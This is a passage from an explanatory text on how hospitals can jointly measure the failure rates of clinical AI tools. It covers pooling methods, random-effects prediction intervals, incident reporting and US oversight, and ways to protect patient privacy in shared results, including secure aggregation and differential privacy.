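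The agreement rate doesn't measure how often the AI fails, because either the AI or the radiologist may be wrong when they disagree, and both may be wrong when they agree, especially if the radiologist saw the AI's result before writing the report. The language model also makes mistakes, which is why the college calls the model's answers "surrogate ground truth". Suppose the AI and the radiologists agree on 96% of scans, and the language model misreads 2% of the reports at random. The registry would measure about 94.2% agreement, so disagreement would appear nearly 50% more common than it is.

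The dashboard also shows a 95% confidence interval for the national rate, which is easy to misread. The interval reflects uncertainty in the national average, not how far one facility's rate might differ from it by chance. If the national rate were 94%, based on 100,000 scans, the interval would extend only about 0.15 percentage points on either side. A facility with 500 scans and a true rate of exactly 94% would have an observed rate outside that interval about nine times in ten.

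### Sending the model to the data

Karargyris and colleagues describe the steps of a federated evaluation on their MedPerf platform. A committee, which may include clinicians, regulators and patient groups, defines the task and the measures. Each hospital labels its own data and runs a standard program that converts the data to a common format and checks for corrupted files. The hospital then downloads the models and runs them on its own machines. Another standard program compares the outputs with the hospital's labels and writes the results to a file, which goes to the MedPerf server only if the hospital approves.

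The shared programs ensure that every hospital computes the measures in the same way. But hospitals may still label their cases differently, so reviewers also need the kind of test set described in the previous section.

The approval step lets hospitals control what they disclose, but it also lets a hospital withhold a bad result after seeing it. If F withheld its result in the six-hospital example, the pooled rate would fall from 0.24% to 0.19%. Sites should therefore commit to reporting before they see their results, and the coordinator should publish how many sites started and how many finished. MedPerf's server records which steps each participant has run, which should make missing results easier to notice.

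MedPerf may also save legal work. Karargyris and colleagues write that hospitals often need several months or more to negotiate a data-sharing agreement. MedPerf aims to shorten this with standard terms, such as a ban on reverse-engineering the models.

Many generative AI tools run only on the vendor's servers, so a developer cannot package them and send them to hospitals. MedPerf can still test these tools, but the hospital has to send patient data to the vendor's service. This adds little exposure for a tool in daily use, because the vendor already processes the same kind of records.

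Researchers have used this approach in Europe too, in the FAMOS project and at some of the hospitals in the tumour competition. The six hospitals could use a much simpler method. They already have the tool, so nobody needs to distribute a model, and each can send the coordinator one row of a spreadsheet. The schools with the essay detector could do the same.

### Why incident reports do not give a failure rate

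Some failures are serious enough to justify a warning before anyone knows how common they are. ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit, has run a free, confidential network for reporting problems with medical devices since 1972. Its experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a risk, ECRI alerts manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ECRI extended the network in August 2026 to cover AI errors, including those that staff catch before they reach a patient.

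To turn such reports into a failure rate, ECRI would need two more numbers:

failure rate = reports / (cases × share of failures that people report)

Suppose a reporting body receives 12 reports about tool X and 3 about tool Y. If hospitals used X for 1,000,000 summaries and Y for 50,000, Y has five times as many reports per summary, even though X has four times as many reports in total. If staff report 10% of X's failures and 50% of Y's, both tools have the same failure rate, 0.012%.

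A vendor could supply the number of cases, since its system produced them. The share of failures that people report is much harder to find, because it depends on whether staff notice a failure and are willing to report it. ECRI's *AI Use in Diagnostic Care, Rural Care Access* (2026) ranks poor recognition and reporting of harm fifth among the year's ten main patient-safety concerns, and a culture of blame eighth. 24x7's *AI in Diagnosis, Rural Care Gaps, Preventable Diseases* notes that such a culture can discourage staff from reporting incidents. The share reported can also change over time, so if ECRI receives more AI reports next year, the tools may have become worse, or more people may have heard of the network.

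Surveys have a similar weakness. ECRI asked 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, about their experience over the past year. Of these, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. In answer to another question, 9% said they knew of an AI error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

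These are percentages of respondents, not of AI outputs, so someone who saw one error counts the same as someone who saw a hundred. A hospital that produces 20,000 summaries a quarter would have about 190 serious errors a year at the pooled rate of 0.24%. If a safety leader there had seen none of them, the most likely explanation would be that nobody was checking for them. The large share of respondents who were unsure also suggests that many hospitals have no routine way to detect errors.

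Incident reports are still useful to a group that is estimating a rate. A single report can reveal a kind of failure nobody had thought of, such as a summary that merges two patients' records. The sites can then add that kind of failure to their protocol and count it in the next random sample.

### Where US oversight stands

ECRI said in its August announcement that healthcare has no central mechanism for tracking how often AI tools produce wrong outputs or how often those outputs reach patients. The FDA has begun to look at the problem. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), dated 30 September by Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the agency asked how people measure the performance of AI medical devices in real use, what data they rely on, what prompts them to investigate further, and how they protect privacy. It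 took comments until 1 December 2025 and said the request was neither draft guidance nor a proposed change in policy.

In its reply to the FDA, *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the American Hospital Association, which lobbies for hospitals, pointed out that the agency's existing reporting system sorts problems only into malfunctions, injuries and deaths, with no details specific to AI. It wanted standards that make vendors responsible for monitoring, partly because some small and rural hospitals lack the staff to do it. It also asked the FDA to confirm that such standards would not apply to administrative tools or clinical decision support. If the FDA agreed, a tool that summarises records might be exempt. The medical informatics association AMIA called for institutions to share data so that they could report aggregate results, according to its *Washington Download*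 (2025).

The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend that hospitals voluntarily send confidential, "blinded" reports of AI safety events to an independent organisation, such as a federally listed Patient Safety Organization, which can pass on the lessons without naming the hospital. Their guidance also mentions a registry that CHAI is planning. They argue that reporting should be voluntary because regulation could hold back useful innovation. Blinding probably makes hospitals more willing to report, but analysts who don't know which hospital sent a report can't match it to the number of cases there, so the report would need to include that number.

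On 18 November 2026, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced that the FDA had contracted ECRI to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use. *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (Health Data Management, 2026) reports that ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help build the framework, which should measure how devices perform over time. Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or names of hospitals. The project could produce the failure rates that ECRI's reporting network cannot, if the hospitals count every use of a device and check a random sample for failures.

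## Combining counts when sites differ

The coordinator has to decide how to combine the six hospitals' counts. Dividing all the failures by all the cases gives the pooled estimate of 0.24%. Averaging the six hospitals' rates instead gives (0.20 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0 + 1.50) / 6 = 0.38%. The gap comes mostly from hospital F, which has 4% of the cases but a sixth of the weight in the plain average.

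### Which average to report

The case-weighted rate, 0.24%, is the chance of a serious error in a summary picked at random from all those reviewed. The plain average, 0.38%, is that chance when someone first picks a hospital at random and then picks one of its summaries at random. A vendor that wants to know how many errors its tool makes in total needs something like the case-weighted rate. The plain average is more useful for judging how well the tool works at a typical customer, large or small.

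Neither may describe the patients the group cares about, because the number of cases a hospital reviews depends on its staff and budget as well as on how many summaries it produces. Suppose that A, B, E and F each produce 20,000 summaries a quarter and C and D produce 10,000 each. To estimate the rate across all 100,000 summaries, the coordinator multiplies each hospital's rate by its share of them:

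0.2 × 0.20% + 0.2 × 0.20% + 0.1 × 0.20% + 0.1 × 0.20% + 0.2 × 0% + 0.2 × 1.50% = 0.42%

This is nearly twice the case-weighted rate, but less precise. The standard error rises from about 20% of the rate to about 30%, because F's 400 reviewed cases now represent 20,000 summaries. The protocol should therefore name the target population too, so that nobody can choose among 0.24%, 0.38% and 0.42% afterwards.

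### Testing whether the sites share one rate

F had 6 failures where the pooled rate predicts about one. The chance of 6 or more is about 0.0005, but that figure applies only to a hospital chosen in advance, and F was singled out because its result was the most extreme of six. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the chance by the number of hospitals, which gives 0.003, so F still looks different. In a network of 200 hospitals of F's size, the same result would be much weaker evidence, because the chance that at least one would do this badly by luck is about 9%.

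Pearson's chi-square test is the usual way to test whether all six hospitals share one failure rate. For each hospital, it squares the difference between observed and expected failures and divides by the expected number, then adds up the results. The total here is about 28.5, of which F contributes 26.5. According to standard tables, the chance of a total this large or larger is about 0.00003 if the hospitals do share one rate. The likelihood-ratio test, another standard method, tests the same hypothesis using the same tables but gives 0.009, about 300 times as large.

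The two disagree because the tables are approximations that work when the expected number of failures at every site is reasonably large. A common rule of thumb is at least five, and only A and B reach it. The coordinator can avoid the tables by calculating what would happen if the 24 failures fell at random among the 10,000 cases. Pearson's total would then reach 28.5 about 0.04% of the time, so the table's answer is too small by a factor of more than ten. All three answers lead to the same conclusion in this example, but in a closer case the conclusion could depend on the choice of test.

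When failures are rare, the test can also miss real differences. If F had found 2 failures instead of 6, its rate would have been 0.5%, two and a half times the rate at A to D. Chance alone would produce 2 or more failures about one time in five. So a test that finds no difference does not show that the sites have the same failure rate. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the standard handbook for combining medical studies, advise against ever using such a test to decide whether to assume a common rate.

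### A model in which rates differ

A random-effects model assumes from the start that each site has its own true rate, and that these rates come from some wider distribution. It has two levels. Within hospital i, the number of failures yᵢ in nᵢ cases follows the binomial distribution, as it would for any repeated trial with a fixed chance of failure pᵢ:

yᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, pᵢ)

Between hospitals, the model needs a shape for the distribution of the true rates. The logit-normal version assumes that their log-odds follow a bell curve with centre μ and standard deviation τ:

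ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

The beta-binomial version uses a beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1, with mean φ and a concentration κ that is larger when the sites are more alike:

pᵢ ~ Beta(κφ, κ(1 − φ))

To fit either model, the coordinator calculates the probability of each hospital's count, averaged over all the true rates the hospital might have, and multiplies the six probabilities together. It then chooses the values of μ and τ, or φ and κ, that make the product largest. The coordinator can do this whenever it can see each site's counts.

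The model also gives a better estimate for each hospital. Stan, a project that makes statistical software, describes three options in a case study. Complete pooling gives every site the same rate, no pooling gives each site only its own, and partial pooling falls between them. In the beta-binomial model, the partially pooled estimate is

(yᵢ + κφ) / (nᵢ + κ)

which treats the other hospitals' experience as if it were κ extra cases with a failure rate of φ. For the six hospitals, the best fit is roughly φ = 0.30% and κ = 730.

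| Hospital | Own rate | Weight on own data | Partially pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20% | 85% | 0.22% |
| B | 0.20% | 77% | 0.22% |
| C | 0.20% | 67% | 0.23% |
| D | 0.20% | 58% | 0.24% |
| E | 0% | 45% | 0.17% |
| F | 1.50% | 35% | 0.73% |

E's estimate rises above zero, and F's falls by half because an extremely high failure rate in a small sample is probably due partly to chance.

Baseball data in Stan's case study show why this usually helps. The data cover 18 players' first 45 turns at bat in the 1970 season. The three best players had hits in 38% of those turns and the three worst in 18%. Over the rest of the season, the two groups' rates were 30% and 29%. Anyone who had predicted those later rates from each player's own early record would have expected a much larger difference.

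Partial pooling is less suitable for finding hospitals with a problem. If F's scanner is feeding the tool unreadable pages, 0.73% understates F's failure rate. The amount of shrinkage also depends on the assumed distribution of rates across hospitals, and the logit-normal model puts F at about 0.93%. The margins of error around such estimates can also be too narrow. *Study specific prediction intervals for random‐effects meta‐analysis* (van Aert, Schmid and colleagues, 2021) found in simulations that they contained the true value much too rarely when the differences between sites were small but not negligible. The coordinator should keep each hospital's raw counts next to its adjusted rate.

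### Zero counts

Many standard programs convert each site's rate to log-odds, treat the result as normally distributed instead of using the binomial distribution, and weight it by its estimated precision. E had no failures, so its log-odds are minus infinity. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to both its failures and its successes, which gives E a rate of 0.5 / 601 = 0.08%. Adding 0.1 instead gives 0.02%, and the data provide no basis for choosing between the two corrections.

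Leaving E out would be worse, because its 600 cases without a failure are evidence, and dropping them would raise the pooled rate to 0.26%. The binomial model needs no correction because it directly uses the probability of seeing no failures, which is (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰ for E.

*Copas‐Heckman‐Type Sensitivity Analysis for Publication Bias in Rare‐Event Meta‐Analysis* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in simulated trials with few events. The standard normal method was substantially biased, while a model that used the exact distribution of the counts had little bias when its assumptions held. Deeks and colleagues also advise against weighting by estimated precision when events are rare.

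*Persistent left ventricular systolic dysfunction at ≥6 months after SARS-CoV-2–associated MIS-C*, a 2026 review of lasting heart weakness in children after a complication of COVID-19, had zero events in seven of its ten patient groups. It used the logit-normal model and tried corrections of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 only to measure how much they changed the result. An older method estimated that none of the variation between groups reflected real differences, but the review did not treat this as proof that the groups were alike, because a difference would have been hard to detect with so few events.

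### From the average to a seventh hospital

The logit-normal model fitted to the six hospitals gives μ = −6.03 (standard error 0.39) and an estimated spread of τ = 0.74. This μ corresponds to a failure rate of 0.24%, which is the model's median rate across hospitals and matches the case-weighted rate only by coincidence. The model's mean rate across hospitals is higher, about 0.32%, because a few hospitals with high rates pull it up.

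With k sites, a 95% confidence interval for the centre is

μ ± t × SE

where t comes from the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For six sites t is 2.57. It is larger than the familiar 1.96 to allow for uncertainty about the spread. The interval on the log-odds scale is −6.03 ± 1.00, which converts to 0.09% to 0.65%.

A seventh hospital will not sit exactly at the centre, so its interval has to include the spread as well. Deeks and colleagues give this formula for a 95% prediction interval:

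μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

The interval here is −6.03 ± 2.57 × √(0.74² + 0.39²), or −6.03 ± 2.15, which converts to an error rate between 0.03% and 2.0%. A hospital about to install the tool could have anywhere from one serious error in 3,600 summaries to one in 50.

Adding more hospitals would bring the standard error toward zero and narrow the confidence interval toward a single value. The prediction interval would stop narrowing at about 0.06% to 1.0% if the spread stayed at 0.74, because the hospitals would still differ.

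The vendor promised a serious-error rate of at most 0.1%. The original pooled interval of 0.15% to 0.36% still applies to the average over these six hospitals' cases, even if their rates differ, so it supports a complaint that the tool broke the promise across the group. A claim about the vendor's typical customer has to use the random-effects interval of 0.09% to 0.65%, which includes 0.1%. If the coordinator had used 1.96 instead of 2.57, that interval would have started at 0.11% and seemed to show that the typical customer's rate also exceeded the limit. *Random effects meta‐analysis*, a simulation study of such intervals, found that the conventional ones are consistently too short when the studies are few and differ a lot, and that they need at least 10 studies to perform reasonably well.

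### How little six sites reveal about the spread

The hospitals have 10,000 cases between them but provide only six observations of how hospitals differ. The 95% interval for τ runs from 0, where all hospitals have the same rate, to about 2, where the middle 95% of hospitals would range from a fiftieth of the typical rate to fifty times as much.

Nearly all the evidence that failure rates vary between hospitals comes from F, a small hospital. Without F, the tool would look predictable, because the best estimate of τ would be zero and the prediction interval for a new hospital would shrink to 0.10% to 0.36%, the same as the confidence interval.

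Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, simulated this problem with between 3 and 100 studies. A 95% prediction interval should cover 95% of the true values on average over many repetitions. In a scenario with seven studies that differed substantially, most methods averaged only 80% to 90% coverage. One method based on repeated random resampling averaged about 94%, but half of its intervals covered 99% or more, and a few covered far less, which pulled the average down. A single published interval may therefore be much too wide or much too narrow, and readers cannot tell which from the interval alone.

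Deeks and colleagues encourage prediction intervals when there are at least about five studies, so the six hospitals barely qualify. The coordinator should publish the interval of 0.03% to 2.0% as a rough guide, along with the number of hospitals and the result without F.

### One sepsis model at four health systems

Real sites can differ a lot even when they follow one protocol. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, the version that Dutta and colleagues ran at Mass General Brigham. The study covered 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all under the Sepsis-3 definition. Each system analysed its own records without sharing patient data. To compare the systems, the researchers found the score threshold at each one that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

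| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

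The share of flagged encounters that really had sepsis, called the positive predictive value, was twice as high in Oregon as in Michigan. Roughly half of that gap arises because sepsis was more common in Oregon. If it had been as common in Michigan, the model's error rates there would have given a positive predictive value of about 19%. The rest arises because the model wrongly flagged 17% of patients without sepsis at its cut-off in Michigan, but only 12% in Oregon. The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth, but fewer than 2% of them had sepsis, so four in five flags were false.

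A cut-off copied from one system to another could also perform badly. Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 to catch 60% of cases, while Emory could catch the same share with a cut-off of 37. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off, it would have missed many more cases.

Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the differences. The model probably detects sepsis present on arrival better than sepsis that develops in hospital, and it did better where more cases began in the emergency department. The two systems with weaker results consisted only of large referral centres, whose patients are more complex. The study also excluded patients whose sepsis began within an hour of arrival if they had no blood count by then, because the model cannot score them reliably. That removed 10% of sepsis cases at Emory but 30% in Michigan. With only four systems and at least three overlapping explanations, nobody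 can tell how much each one matters.

Each of the four hospital systems fine-tuned the model on data from its own past patients before using it, so the study compares four local versions of one product. That is a fair test of what customers get, but it cannot show how the model would perform at a hospital that skips fine-tuning.

Applying the random-effects formulas to the four AUCs would give an average of about 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.79 to 0.93 and a prediction interval of 0.62 to 0.97. Four sites are too few to make the prediction interval reliable, but its width suggests that the average may not apply to a fifth health system. Wong and colleagues therefore tell health systems to test the model locally.

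### An average over 34 studies

Adding more studies does not solve the problem. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) combined 34 studies of sepsis models and found a pooled AUC of 0.913 (confidence interval 0.887 to 0.933). The prediction interval was 0.660 to 0.983, which runs from mediocre to almost perfect, so the pooled figures alone overstate how reliably such models separate patients who will develop sepsis from those who won't.

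On the log-odds scale, the pooled AUC is 2.35, its standard error is about 0.14, and τ² is 0.665. With 34 studies, t is 2.03, so the formula above gives a prediction interval of 2.35 ± 2.03 × √(0.665 + 0.14²). The variance between studies, τ², makes up 97% of the sum under the square root, so another hundred similar studies would narrow the confidence interval but hardly change the prediction interval.

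The studies covered different models, hospital departments and warning times, so a wide range is to be expected. Fourteen relied on public datasets, several on the same ones, so the 34 studies did not cover 34 separate groups of patients. When Lee and colleagues kept only one study from each family of overlapping datasets, 22 remained. The pooled AUC rose slightly to 0.923, and the prediction interval was still 0.683 to 0.985. Lee and colleagues declined to present the pooled AUC as a figure that would hold in a new hospital.

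### Looking for the cause

A random-effects model measures differences between sites but doesn't explain them, and an explanation is more useful when the group can find one. Suppose the six hospitals find that 150 of the 10,000 summaries were based on scanned paper. Those summaries contain 6 failures (4%), and the other 9,850 contain 18 (0.18%). A new hospital that scans a fifth of its records could then expect a failure rate of about 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 0.18% = 0.95%, while one that scans nothing could expect 0.18%. Both forecasts are more useful than a range of 0.03% to 2.0%, although the 4% is based on only six failures.

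Sites can investigate such causes without sharing records. For a single yes-or-no factor like scanned paper, each hospital only has to report separate counts for the two groups. For several factors at once, *Bayesian Federated Inference for regression models based on non-shared multicenter data sets* (Jonker, Pazira and Coolen, 2024) describes a method in which each site fits a regression model to its own data and sends the coordinator the estimates and their precision. The coordinator combines them in a single round, and can let each site keep its own baseline rate while all sites share the effects of factors such as age. With large samples, the result is as precise as an analysis of the combined records. The method would not be reliable with only a handful of failures per hospital, because its approximations need plenty of data.

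### When not to publish a single figure

If the sites counted different kinds of failure or ran materially different versions of the tool, no weighting can fix the average, and the coordinator should report the groups separately. The same applies when the sites differ so much that the average describes none of them. Deeks and colleagues warn that assuming one common effect in such cases can produce an effect that exists in no actual population and a confidence interval that is both meaningless and too narrow.

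Smaller differences matter when they change what people should do. If hospitals would stop using the tool at a failure rate of 1%, all of them would keep using it if they relied on a headline figure of 0.24%. But F's observed rate is above that limit, and the prediction interval for a new hospital includes rates on both sides of it. If every plausible rate were between 0.1% and 0.4%, relying on the headline figure would do no harm, because every hospital would make the same choice.

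Dropping F to tidy the average is risky. Deeks and colleagues point out that almost any study differs from the others in some way, so people can always find a reason to exclude an inconvenient result. They recommend showing the analysis with and without the outlying study. For the six hospitals, that means publishing 0.24% for all six and 0.19% without F, and saying that F's rate was much higher and is still unexplained. Until someone has read F's six faulty summaries, other hospitals should check a sample of their own summaries before relying on either number.

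## Limiting what the shared figures reveal

If the six hospitals publish a failure rate of 0.24% for all six and 0.19% without F, anyone who knows how many cases each hospital reviewed can work out F's result. The only counts that fit those rates are 24 in 10,000 and 18 in 9,600, so F had 6 failures in 400 cases. This may not be a problem for F, because it has to explain its result anyway. But some summary figures reveal more than a hospital's total, including which patients were ill.

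### What performance scores give away

Sites that test a risk score together often want to publish its ROC curve, and the area under this curve is the AUC. For every cut-off, the curve shows the share of ill patients the model catches and the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags. An analyst draws it by going through the patients from the highest score to the lowest, moving one step up for each ill patient and one step right for each healthy one. If no two patients have the same score, the curve shows every patient's diagnosis in order of score.

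Suppose a curve for five patients goes up, right, up, right, right. Someone already knows four of them: an ill patient with a score of 90, and healthy patients with scores of 70, 40 and 20. The curve for those four alone would go up, right, right, right. The extra step is the third one, which goes up, so the fifth patient is ill and has a score between 40 and 70.

Matthews and Harel (2013), in *An examination of data confidentiality and disclosure issues related to publication*, tried this on simulated test results. They recovered the missing patients' disease status exactly, but only the ranks of their scores. Whitehill (2015), in *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests*, reports that the simulation had 100 records and the attacker knew 90 of them. In a joint evaluation by six hospitals, five that pooled their records would know every record except the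 sixth's. Matthews and Harel's follow-up, *Examining statistical disclosure issues involving digital images of ROC curves* (2015), looked at what an attacker can learn from just a picture of the curve.

The AUC is a single number and usually reveals less, but it can still reveal a lot about a small test set. In one of Whitehill's examples, a model gives four cases probabilities of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. An AUC of exactly 0.75 is possible only if the cases at 0.5 and 0.9 are the positive ones. In another, with 55 positive and 45 negative cases, an AUC of 0.985 means that the 17 highest-scoring cases must be positive and the 7 lowest-scoring must be negative. The attacker has to know the order of the scores, which a vendor often does because its own servers produced them. Larger test sets are generally safer because more combinations of labels fit the same AUC, but *How Does Knowledge of the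 AUC Constrain the Set of Possible Ground-truth* (2017) found that the number of combinations can fall for a while as the test set grows.

Log-loss, another common score, reveals much more. It is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* (Aggarwal, Xu and colleagues, 2020) shows that an attacker who chooses the predictions can work out every label from a single score. For two patients, for example, the attacker could submit a 5/7 chance of illness for the first and 11/13 for the second.

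| First patient | Second patient | Product of the probabilities | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Healthy | 2/7 × 2/13 = 4/91 | 1.56 |
| Healthy | Ill | 2/7 × 11/13 = 22/91 | 0.71 |
| Ill | Healthy | 5/7 × 2/13 = 10/91 | 1.10 |
| Ill | Ill | 5/7 × 11/13 = 55/91 | 0.25 |

Each possible answer has a different log-loss, so a score of 0.71 means that only the second patient is ill. With more patients, the attacker uses a different prime for each one. The top of the fraction is then a product of 2s and the primes of the ill patients. Because a number has only one prime factorisation, this product identifies the patients who are ill.

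This attack needs a model that returns preset numbers for particular patients, so the main threat is a dishonest developer. It also needs a score reported to many decimal places. A three-digit score has only about 1,000 possible values, enough to distinguish every combination of labels for nine patients but not ten. If the sites also publish the AUC to three digits, Aggarwal and colleagues' formula raises the limit to 19 patients. Rounding is therefore a useful defence, as long as the developer cannot submit a series of models and work through the patients in batches.

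### Finding one site's count by subtraction

The six hospitals share only their counts of failures and cases, which reveal far less about individual patients than their records would. But the combined totals can still reveal one hospital's result. Suppose hospital E leaves the group and the coordinator recalculates the totals from the other five hospitals' unchanged counts. If the totals go from 24 failures in 10,000 cases to 24 in 9,400, then E had no failures in its 600 cases.

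Individual counts can be worked out even if no hospital leaves the group permanently. If hospitals A and B together report 13 failures, B and C report 8, and A and C report 11, then A had (13 + 11 − 8) / 2 = 8, B had 5 and C had 3. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (So, Güler and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem in federated learning, where a server often picks a random subset of participants for each round. If the participants' values stay the same, the server can recover them all after a number of rounds roughly proportional to the number of participants. This is harder when the values change, as the hospitals' counts will each quarter. Repeated releases raise further problems, which a later section covers.

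So and colleagues address this by restricting which participants can appear together, so that combining totals never isolates a group smaller than a chosen size. The hospitals could form fixed pairs (A with B, C with D, and E with F) that join and leave only together. If E left, F's figures would be removed too, and the coordinator would learn only that the pair had 6 failures in 1,000 cases. The remaining total would contain a quarter fewer failures, making the estimate somewhat less precise. So and colleagues found the same trade-off, with stronger protection meaning fewer participants per round.

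### Adding up numbers without seeing them

Secure aggregation lets the coordinator compute a total without seeing the individual counts. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a version developed at Google for mobile phones. Every pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts, so the random numbers cancel in the total.

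For example, hospitals A, B and C might have 8, 5 and 3 failures. They do their arithmetic modulo 100, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 100, so 107 becomes 7 and −140 becomes 60. The modulus has to be larger than any possible total. A and B agree on the number 37, A and C on 62, and B and C on 81.

| Hospital | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 + 37 + 62 = 107 | 7 |
| B | 5 − 37 + 81 = 49 | 49 |
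| C | 3 − 62 − 81 = −140 | 60 |

The coordinator adds 7, 49 and 60 to get 116, then subtracts 100 to get 16. This is the correct total because each secret number was added once and subtracted once. The three numbers the coordinator received look random, and they fit counts of 8, 5 and 3 exactly as well as counts of 0, 0 and 16.

The hospitals can send several figures this way at once, such as failures and cases. They can also choose the secret numbers without meeting. Each hospital publishes a key through the coordinator, and each pair then uses their keys in a standard method called Diffie–Hellman key agreement to derive a shared secret that the coordinator cannot compute.

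The simple version fails if a site drops out. Suppose C agrees on its secret numbers and then loses its connection. A and B have sent 7 and 49, which add up to 56 instead of 13 because C's two numbers have not cancelled. To prepare for this, each site splits its key into shares and gives one to every other site. Any t shares are enough to rebuild the key, while fewer reveal nothing about it. If C disappears, the other sites send the coordinator their shares of C's key, and the coordinator reconstructs 62 and 81 and removes them from the total.

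This creates another problem if C was only slow. If its 60 arrives after the coordinator has reconstructed its secret numbers, the coordinator can compute 60 + 62 + 81 = 203 and read off C's count of 3. Bonawitz and colleagues have each site add a second random number, which it also splits into shares. If C's is 25, C sends 85 instead of 60. For each site, the others then release shares of its key if it dropped out or of its second number if it reported, but never both. A coordinator with C's key and its late message would get 28, which doesn't reveal the true count.

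### What secure aggregation assumes

The number of shares, t, determines how much collusion and how many dropouts the system can tolerate. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, prove that if everyone follows the steps, a coordinator working with fewer than t sites learns only the total of the remaining sites. With six hospitals and t = 4, the coordinator could conspire with three of them and still learn only the combined count of the other three. The system would still work if two hospitals dropped out. Raising t to 5 protects against four conspiring hospitals but allows only one dropout.

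The 2016 paper gives minimum values of t for different threats. It must be more than half the participants if the coordinator is curious but honest, two thirds if the coordinator may lie about who has dropped out, and four fifths if the coordinator can also read some participants' memory. A coordinator could also invent participants. If five of the six hospitals were fakes it controlled, it could subtract their numbers from the total to find the real hospital's. The 2017 version prevents this with a trusted register of keys. Six hospitals that know each other could confirm their keys by phone instead.

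No choice of t protects against what the total itself reveals. A knows that it had 8 failures, so it can work out from a total of 24 that the others had 16. *Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers* (Cormode and Markov, 2022) points out that someone who knows every input except one can find the last by subtraction. A total of zero reveals that every hospital had no failures. Subtotals are riskier for the same reason, and *Secret Sharing Sharing For Highly Scalable Secure Aggregation* (2022) warns that the sum for a small group reveals much more than the sum for everyone. Limiting what the total reveals requires changing it slightly.

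### Differential privacy

Differential privacy does this by adding random noise. Stoddard, Chen and Machanavajjhala (2014), in *Differentially Private Algorithms for Empirical Machine Learning*, give the usual definition. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one protected unit, such as one patient's record. A randomised method M is ε-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set S of possible results,

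Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The privacy parameter, ε (epsilon), limits how much one record can affect the chance of any result. One record can change that chance by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε = 1. Suppose a journalist who knows all the other verdicts thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain patient's summary contained a serious error. After seeing the published figure, the journalist could raise that estimate to 23% at most. At ε = 0.1, the limit would be 11%.

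The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity of the figure, meaning the most that one protected unit can change it. In the six hospitals' protocol, each patient contributes one summary, and each summary adds either 0 or 1 to the failures. The sensitivity of the total is therefore 1. (The number of reviewed cases is public and needs no noise.) The standard method draws the noise z from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and a density proportional to

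e^(−|z| / b), where b = sensitivity / ε

If one patient's verdict changes, the true total moves by at most 1, so the probability of any published value changes by a factor of at most e^(1/b). This equals e^ε, as the definition requires.

The standard deviation of Laplace noise is √2 × b. At ε = 1, b is 1, so the standard deviation is about 1.4 failures. The noise is within 3 failures of zero 95% of the time. Chance variation in which summaries contain errors is larger, giving the total of 24 a standard deviation of √24, or about 4.9.

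This assumes that someone trustworthy knows the exact total and adds the noise once. If the hospitals don't trust the coordinator with their exact counts, each can add its own noise before reporting, as in *DPAUC* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2022). Variances of independent noise add, so the noise in the total has a variance of 6 × 2 = 12 and a standard deviation of about 3.5.

The most cautious option is randomised response, which adds noise to every record separately. The true verdict on each summary stays the same with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε), or 73% at ε = 1, and flips with probability f = 27%. Among 10,000 summaries with 24 failures, about 2,700 would carry the label "failure", nearly all of them wrongly. The coordinator can correct for this on average:

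estimated failures = (reported failures − 10,000 × f) / (1 − 2f)

The random flips give the reported number a standard deviation of √(10,000 × f × (1 − f)), or about 44. Dividing by 1 − 2f, which is 0.46, raises the standard deviation to 96 failures, four times the number the coordinator is trying to estimate.

| Where the noise goes in | Noise (standard deviation) | Noise and chance variation together |
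|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 4.9 |
| Once, into the total | 1.4 | 5.1 |
| Into each hospital's count | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Into every record | 96 | 96 |

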